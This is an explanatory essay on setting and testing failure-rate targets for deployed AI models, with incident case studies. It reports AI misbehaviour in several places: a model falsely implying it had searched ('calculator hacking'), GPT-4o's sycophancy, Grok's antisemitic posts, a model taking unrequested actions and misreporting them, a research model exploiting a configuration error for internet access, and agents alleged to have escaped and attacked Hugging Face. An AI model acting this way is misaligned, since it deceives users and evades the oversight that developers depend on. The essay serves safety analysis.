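The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

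Replaying old conversations has an advantage over inventing test cases, because a model is less likely to treat them as a test. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and a similar share of replayed ones, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations.

Replay works less well when the model uses tools. An agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, when a model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original transcript,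 the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

The digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in a similar way. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations took under ten minutes and revealed failed tool calls and a configuration that lacked the software for reading tool calls. Tools that could change an account returned made-up responses, so the simulation couldn't test the effects of real changes. Even if all 100 conversations in a batch go well, the true failure rate could still be 3% by the rule of three.

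OpenAI's much larger samples have the same limit. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

### Why a staged release misses rare failures

To compare an old failure rate p₁ with a new one p₂, a developer needs about this many requests in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, so the comparison will report a difference 5% of the time when the two versions are equally good. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. For a rise from one to two failures per million, p₁ + p₂ is 0.000003 and p₂ − p₁ is 0.000001, so n is about 24 million.

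The table shows how long this would take if the service had 2.5 billion requests a day and sent 1% of them to the new version.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Requests in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 24,000 | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 24 million | About a day |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 1.6 billion | About 2 months |
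| 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 24 billion | About 2.6 years |

If the developer compares the trial group with all the other traffic, the old rate is known almost exactly, so the trial group can be about half as large. The last row would still take well over a year. A failure that happens once in a billion requests would have about a 2.5% chance of appearing in the trial on any one day. After full release, it would happen two or three times a day.

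These figures also assume that the developer recognises every failure. In practice, a judge would have to read tens of millions of answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 100,000, the apparent rates would be 11 and 12 per million instead of 1 and 2, and detecting the difference would take about 180 million requests in each group.

Monitoring more kinds of failure produces more false warnings. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference when nothing has changed. A stricter level reduces this risk but requires more requests.

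The two groups also need to run at the same time, because failure rates change as users and circumstances do. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more while one model was in use than between successive models. Some of this variation came from updates to the standing instructions and other adjustments, so a developer comparing this week with last week could easily credit or blame the wrong change.

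A staged release is still useful because it exposes common faults quickly and limits how many people they affect. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had other causes besides small samples.

### The update to GPT-4o that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

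OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, but neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number who received sycophantic answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. During training, the company scores a model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

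A small change in the balance between signals can reverse a model's preference. Suppose a frank answer scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 60% of the total, the frank answer wins by 6.2 to 6.0. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 6.0.

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement to weigh against the positive results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial would probably have made matters worse by giving stronger evidence that users liked the new version, when the fault was its tendency to please them.

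Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the figures looked good. It also planned early trials with volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from those it wanted. OpenAI's published policy already had a section against sycophancy, but the company had no required test for it.

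### Faults in serving and configuring Claude

A model's answers can get worse without any change to the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the serving software that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic over the servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

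The share of users affected was higher than the share of requests affected because each person sends many requests. The errors also came in clusters, since the system tended to keep sending a conversation to the same server. This made the problem worse for the affected users, while others noticed nothing.

Another fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a Thai word could appear in the middle of an English answer. On 2 September Anthropic reversed the change that caused the fault, but it didn't say how many people were affected.

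The last fault was in software that quickly finds the most probable tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models, but again did not say how many users were affected.

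Anthropic tests changes on small groups of users first, but its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in an average. If 5% of requests normally go badly, and misrouting raises that to 15% for 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises to 5.08%. Detecting that increase would take about 1.2 million requests in each group.

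The three faults also produced different symptoms on different machines, which made users' complaints look like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the live service, and with better tools for investigating complaints. It also replaced the faulty token search with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

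A similar problem occurred in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code and two related products to three changes:

| Change | Period | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept clearing it, so the model became forgetful |
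| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Less text | Lower coding quality |

The bug in the second change got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the engineers' own sessions. The instruction in the third change passed weeks of internal testing. When engineers later removed lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

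Anthropic did not say how many users were affected, but it reset usage limits for all subscribers. It promised to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions more broadly, and to use longer trial periods and more gradual releases for changes that might reduce the quality of answers. It also said more of its staff would use the public version of the tool.

### Grok's outdated instructions

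xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some code that Grok depended on, and the change brought outdated instructions back into use. Grok began to praise Hitler, post antisemitic replies and call itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, which says the change was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

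xAI tested the instructions separately and in combination to find the harmful lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of a post and to reply like a human. As a result, Grok repeated and strengthened the hate speech it found in a thread. None of these lines tells the model to be antisemitic, so someone reading them without running the model could easily have approved them.

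In its explanation, xAI did not say how many users saw the posts or what checks it had made before release. Employees noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, and if the 16-hour figure is right, Grok ran until about 3 p.m. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new instructions.

xAI had already promised better checks. In May, an employee had added a claim about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's instructions without approval. The company then said it would require reviews of such changes and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock, according to CNBC Africa. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked which of those checks existed and whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs.

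The July failure also affected the next model. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI said this had led to undesirable results, according to Fortune (2025). The company adjusted the instructions again. The Decoder describes changes to Grok's instructions as fast and cheap but risky. Because they reach every user at once, they are useful in an emergency but dangerous if nobody reviews them.

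### Whether patching can keep up

After each of these incidents, the developer added checks or made repairs for that fault. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy, and Anthropic tests for unexpected characters. Such tests help prevent the same failure from recurring, but the next failure may be different. Anthropic improved its evaluations after the 2025 faults, but they still did not catch the changes to Claude Code in 2026.

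Adjustments can also spread in unintended ways. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and other creatures so often. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to contain one as any other response. The pattern then spread to responses without that personality, partly because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training material.

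Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but OpenAI didn't find the cause until after it released GPT-5.4. By then, the company had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so engineers added an instruction to suppress it. This habit was harmless, but a dangerous one could persist in the same way if it were equally hard to trace.

Live traffic reveals problems that nobody would have thought to test for. No test set covered goblins, and OpenAI looked for them because users complained about the model's tone and a researcher had noticed the word. The misrouting of Claude's requests happened only on the live service, so test questions alone could not have revealed it. OpenAI did find that an automated review of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one failure, and a fairly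 common one. The October 2025 update shows that a large repair doesn't have to do much damage elsewhere.

The case for patching is strongest when a failure is frequent and does little harm each time, because the developer can count it, change something and see whether the count falls. For a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations and could kill someone, the first sign in live traffic may be a death. Developers have to look for such failures before release, with tests built around the danger, and sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

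## Setting reliability targets for a deployed model

Before a developer can hold back a model as OpenAI did, it has to decide how much failure to accept. Engineers who run large websites decide this in advance by setting a target and an allowance for missing it. The same method suits a chatbot's common, minor failures. For catastrophic failures, the target failure rate would have to be so low that no test could confirm it, so developers also need ways to limit the damage.

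### Service level objectives and error budgets

A service level objective (SLO) is a target for a service's reliability, such as answering 99.99% of requests successfully. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains how the company uses SLOs in site reliability engineering, its method of running large services. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can return up to 250 errors a day and still meet a 99.99% target.

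An error budget is the amount of failure that an SLO allows. If the SLO for a quarter is 99.999%, the budget is 0.001% of requests, and a fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail uses a fifth of it. While some budget remains, developers can release new features. When it runs out, they slow or stop releases and work on reliability. This settles a recurring argument between the people who want to release quickly and those who keep the service running, but only if the second group has the authority to stop a launch.

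Google deliberately doesn't aim for 100% reliability. Each further improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before, and users hardly notice it because their phones and internet connections fail more often than the service. In one of Google's examples, a service with $1 million in revenue would gain $900 by going from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900.

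These arguments are weaker for harmful answers. Users who already get connection errors may not notice a few more, but a wrong dose of medicine does the same damage however poor the connection is. The $900 also includes only the company's lost revenue, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a wrong dose.

### What changes when the failure is a harmful answer

A server can count its own error messages, but counting harmful answers takes a judge. If p is the true failure rate, c is the share of failures the judge catches and f is its false-alarm rate, the judge will report:

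measured rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the SLO allows one bad answer in 10,000 and the service meets it exactly. A judge that catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 will report 1.9 bad answers in 10,000. The developer would then stop releases for no reason. If people have checked enough of the judge's decisions to estimate c and f, the developer can correct the figure:

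p = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

This gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. But if the true rate were one in 100 million, the same judge would raise about 11,000 false alarms for every failure it caught. A tiny error in the estimate of f would then affect the result more than the real failures.

At Google, a monitoring system measures reliability independently of the two teams. Behavioural targets lack this independence because the developer writes the policy and chooses the judge, and relaxing either one makes the service appear to fail less. Even upgrading the judge in good faith can shift the figures, so the developer should have the old and new judges score the same sample before comparing results.

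Differences in severity also complicate reliability targets. Google compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the problem quickly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, taking down the whole service is appropriate. The error count could be the same in both cases, so even for conventional software Google doesn't count all errors against a single error budget.

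Separate failure budgets for each severity class prevent a developer from offsetting severe failures with reductions in minor ones. If the developer instead used a single weighted total, with a weight of perhaps 1 for a needless refusal and 100,000 for an answer that kills someone, it could offset a death by preventing 100,000 needless refusals.

Because risk is uneven across requests, a service can also meet its overall target while often failing one group. Suppose questions about children's medicines make up 1% of requests and get a bad answer once in 200 times, while everything else fails about once in 20,000. The whole service then fails about once in 10,000 requests, which meets the target, but parents asking about medicines get bad answers at 50 times the target rate and receive about half of all bad answers. The developer can set a separate target for such a group if it knows which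 group to examine. It may also have to sample the group more heavily, since a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about 100 of these questions.

A freeze on releases is also a weaker remedy for harmful answers than for outages. Outages often follow software changes, so making fewer changes helps prevent them. But a model already in use will keep giving harmful answers during a freeze, and the freeze may delay the repair. When a behavioural budget runs out, the developer needs to lower the failure rate, for example by making a guardrail stricter, removing a tool or going back to an earlier version.

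### Targets for a billion requests a day

The table shows an example of separate budgets for a service with a billion requests a day. The tolerated numbers are invented, and the number of tests comes from the 3/n rule.

| Severity class | Example | Tolerated number | Failure rate | Tests needed without a failure | Can testing confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A wrong date that the user can correct | 100,000 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Yes |
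| Serious | A dangerous dose, or a customer's files lost for good | 10 a day | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | Only with an excellent judge |
| Catastrophic | Help that leads to an attack with many deaths | 1 a century | 1 in 36.5 trillion | 110 trillion | No |

An error budget works well for the minor class. A random sample of a million requests a day would contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate the daily rate to within about 20% and to notice if the budget is running out.

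For the serious class, a large developer can produce 300 million test answers, but judging them is harder. If the judge misses 30% of serious failures, finding none in the test shows only that the rate is probably below one in 70 million. Live sampling is too slow, since a sample of a million requests a day would contain a serious failure about once every 100 days. The developer would therefore have to screen nearly all traffic, probably with a cascade.

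Testing whether a model meets its target for catastrophic failures is impractical. At 500 tokens per answer, the test would use more tokens than Google's model APIs process in three years. An error budget couldn't guide decisions either, because the failure count would stay at zero until the first catastrophe.

A developer can make the problem more manageable by splitting it into steps:

rate of disasters = share of requests that seek such help × chance that the model gives it × chance that the help leads to a disaster

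Suppose a model receives 100 requests a day for help with a weapon that could kill many people, and one in 1,000 people who got that help would manage to use it. The model would receive 3.65 million such requests in a century, so it could help with one in 3,650 of them and still meet the target. About 11,000 tests without a failure would be enough to confirm that rate.

This is a much easier test, but it depends on guesses. If one in 10 of the people the model helped could carry out an attack, the target would allow it to help with only one request in 365,000. Determined attackers would also succeed more often than a random sample of such requests suggests.

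### Aviation and industrial safety

Civil aviation's target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At one per billion hours, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft in Littlewood and Strigini's example, which flies about 3.3 million hours a year, would have one such failure in about 300 years. At one failure per billion requests, a service with a billion requests a day would have about one failure every day. But an air crash can kill hundreds of people, while most chatbot failures hurt nobody.

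Factories and chemical plants often follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels. Each level sets one failure limit for systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that run continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems needed at most once a year | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
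|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

A guardrail on a large chatbot is in constant use, so the right-hand column would apply. The number of failures allowed depends on what counts as one system. If the whole service is one system, even the loosest limit, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, allows one failure in about 11 years, or one in 4 trillion requests. If each person's conversation is a system, with a request every minute, the same limit allows one failure in 6 million requests, or 167 a day across the service. A developer that borrows a target from another industry therefore has to state what it counts as one system.

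Another difference is how engineers show that a system meets its target. IEC 61508 treats software faults as design mistakes, so it prescribes methods of writing and checking software for each level instead of relying on a measured failure rate. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the same approach in critical computer systems generally. Testing can't demonstrate a typical requirement of less than one failure in a billion demands, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong.

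Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is infeasible for AI at present, because training produces a model whose inner workings are opaque. They therefore advise against relying mainly on the model to avoid faults. They recommend surrounding it with simpler guards and planning how to contain and recover from the failures that still occur.

### Designing for the failures that remain

The expected harm from a service depends on more than its failure rate:

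expected harm = number of requests × failure rate × average harm per failure

If a developer can't show that the failure rate is low enough, it can still reduce the harm each failure does. Suppose a shopping agent makes a million purchases a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If the payment software refuses anything over $50, the day's 100 wrong purchases can cost at most $5,000 in total. But a fault that made every purchase wrong could cost up to $50 million a day, so the developer also needs a limit on total spending.

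Simple software can enforce a spending limit by comparing two numbers, but deciding whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous requires another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where a guard often needs AI to recognise other vehicles. A developer can therefore be much more confident in limits on a model's actions than in checks on its words.

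Making actions reversible also reduces harm. If deleted files stay in a recovery folder for 30 days, and users notice and restore 95% of the ones an agent deleted by mistake, permanent losses fall by 95%, as they would if the agent made a twentieth as many mistakes. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *1% Error Rate, 10 Million Users* makes reversibility one of the main conditions for accepting a known error rate. An agent can leave time to cancel an email by saving it as a draft or delaying sending it, but it can't undo publishing a password or showing a user an answer.

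A system needs a safe state to fall back to when a check fails or it detects trouble. A train can stop. A chatbot can refuse, pass the request to a less capable model or show a fixed message. Silence isn't always safe, since a suicidal user needs at least the number of a crisis line. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer's files could lose them, so the agent should copy every file before deleting any originals.

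According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models stops too. Under the same rule, a fault in a public chatbot's control system would cause an outage for every user.

The speed of withdrawal matters because harm accumulates until a bad change is gone:

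extra failures = extra failures per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to withdraw)

Suppose a change to the standing instructions makes one answer in 10,000 seriously harmful. At a billion requests a day, that is about 69 harmful answers a minute. If the change stayed live for 16 hours, as xAI's outdated instructions for Grok did, it would cause about 67,000. With a staged release to 1% of users, it would cause about 670 in the same time. A shutdown that took only 35 seconds would hardly reduce these totals if the developer took 15 hours to notice the problem.

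The hardest fault to plan for is one that reaches all users at once because they share one model. Suppose one update in 1,000 contains a hidden fault that makes 1% of answers harmful. With weekly updates, such a fault would occur about once every 19 years on average. Daily failure counts would look excellent until then, and afterwards the service would give 10 million harmful answers a day.

A developer can prepare to withdraw a faulty model by keeping an older version ready, with enough servers to take over all the traffic, and by practising the switch. The older version may have the same fault, so essential functions such as crisis information shouldn't depend on any language model. A judge built from the faulty model may not detect the problem, which is a reason to build the judge from a different model. Hospitals and other organisations that build on the model also need their own fallback,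 because withdrawing the model cuts them all off at once.

### The dispute over acceptable rates

The argument for accepting some failures is that people may make more mistakes without the model. Suppose that 1,000 parents a year would give a child the wrong dose if they relied on memory or a friend's advice, but only 100 would if they asked a chatbot. Withdrawing the chatbot because of its errors would then lead to 900 more wrong doses a year. Cars and medicines also harm some of their users, but few people would ban them all.

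The comparison depends on accurate figures and the right choice of alternative. A chatbot might do better than a friend's guess but worse than the pharmacist some parents would otherwise have called. Easy access also leads people to ask more often, so total harm can rise even if each answer is safer than the alternative. Human mistakes vary from one adviser to the next, while a model can give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks.

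Another objection is that a low failure rate does not excuse the harm to any one person. A parent whose child was poisoned gains nothing from the 900 errors avoided elsewhere and probably never agreed to the risk, while the developer earns money from the service. A low average is an especially poor defence if the developer knew that the model failed on questions about children's medicines 50 times as often as the target allowed and did not fix the problem.

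Defenders of a tolerable rate can reply that withdrawing the chatbot also harms people, even though nobody can identify the children it would have protected. That is a good reason to keep a service that does more good than harm, but the developer still owes something to the people it has harmed. Similarly, the United States accepts that vaccines will injure a few people, and it runs a programme that compensates those people without requiring proof that the manufacturer was at fault.

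Critics of setting a tolerable failure rate argue that no rate is acceptable for catastrophic failures, because society may not get the chance to learn from an engineered pandemic as it can from a thousand wrong dates. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing with new technology, but not where failure would be irreversible or threaten human existence. In those cases, they suggest watching for early warnings and near misses so that people can act before a disaster. Tests also can't confirm a failure rate of one in 36.5 trillion, so a developer that claims to meet one is asking the public to trust its assumptions.

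A literal demand for zero risk would rule out almost any capable model, and withholding a model that could help cure diseases also leads to deaths. A more workable rule would require the developer to contain the danger before release and to stop if it finds a serious breach, even if nobody has been hurt. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* came close to this. Under it, the company would not release a model with a "High" capability for severe harm until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a "Critical" capability also required safeguards during development.

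The words "sufficiently minimized" leave OpenAI to judge how much risk can remain. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for Astra's release, not by banning it.

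Dhar and Sedoc argue in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026) that hard guarantees from AI are practically impossible, and that governments should regulate how people use it. Their evidence comes from DBOT, a system of language-model agents they built to value companies the way their colleague Aswath Damodaran does. Damodaran changes his valuation of a company only when there is new information. DBOT's valuations vary even without it, and about two-thirds fall within roughly 7% of the average. If they follow a bell curve, about one in 20 differs from the average by more than 14%.

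Whether variation in a model's output is acceptable depends on the use. Dhar and Sedoc say people might welcome variation in house designs, but not in financial or mental health advice. They want operators to measure the variation and regulators to set limits for each use. A financial tool might have to disclose its expected variation, and a companion chatbot might need age checks and a way to recognise users at risk. Dhar and Sedoc compare this to finance, where banks set up compliance departments after fines and new laws.

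The proposal works best for a product with one purpose. A general chatbot receives questions about house design and suicide in the same window, so applying different rules to each requires a classifier to tell them apart, and that classifier will make mistakes. Variation is also only part of the problem, since a tool can give the same terrible valuation every time. Rules on use may do little about a model that exceeds its instructions, as in the proposal's opening example of Anthropic's agents exploiting flaws in government websites.

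Others still hope for guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a system with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will stay within them. Unlike sampling, such a proof could cover every possible input, including rare ones that no tester would find.

The proof would be only as good as the world model and the definition of acceptable outcomes. For an agent that must never write outside one folder, both are fairly simple. For a chatbot, the proof would need a mathematical account of how an answer might affect the person reading it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. That seems fair for chatbots, but less fair for limits on an agent's tools, where the rules are simple enough to state exactly.

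### How safety targets affect releases

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a target can stop a planned release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, and that it was expected to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not go ahead with the release, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

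IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that, in tests, the model could take actions nobody had asked for and then misreport them. The combination is worse than either fault alone because misreporting makes the unauthorised actions harder to find. A developer that relied on the model's own reports to count failures would undercount them.

OpenAI explained its general approach in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. According to EconoTimes, the company says stronger evidence requirements slow releases but give it more confidence to proceed.

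The same post reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because of a single breach. Monitors had detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI used the pause to investigate and close the gap. Under an ordinary error budget, the team could have recorded one failure and continued.

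Monitoring at this level takes a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. As the title suggests, a company that has to meet voluntary targets can also rewrite them, which is a weakness of such targets. A rewrite may make the rules stricter, but outsiders have to compare the versions to find out.

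OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it difficult to match the rigour of those industries.

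### Reporting serious incidents

Some incident reporting is now required by law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

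To meet its legal duties, OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework. It covers foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These thresholds set a minimum severity for the catastrophic class, but not a tolerated frequency.

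Brinsa (2026) explains in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that enforcement powers under the European rules are already active, but the main requirements for high-risk systems have been delayed by sixteen months. The delay came with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

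An attack in July 2026 tested the reporting duty. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and cites the company's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. California is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring safeguards.

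OpenAI reported the attack to the European authorities, but lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it had to. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) says the AI Act may not have required a report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. By late November, the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

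Reporting rules work best for a single large event that people notice. The ten serious failures a day in the table above would happen to ten people who don't know one another, perhaps in ten countries. If one of these failures caused a death, it could meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but the family may never connect the death with a chatbot's answer. Often only the developer has the records to make that connection, and it can do so only if its monitoring flagged the answer as harmful.
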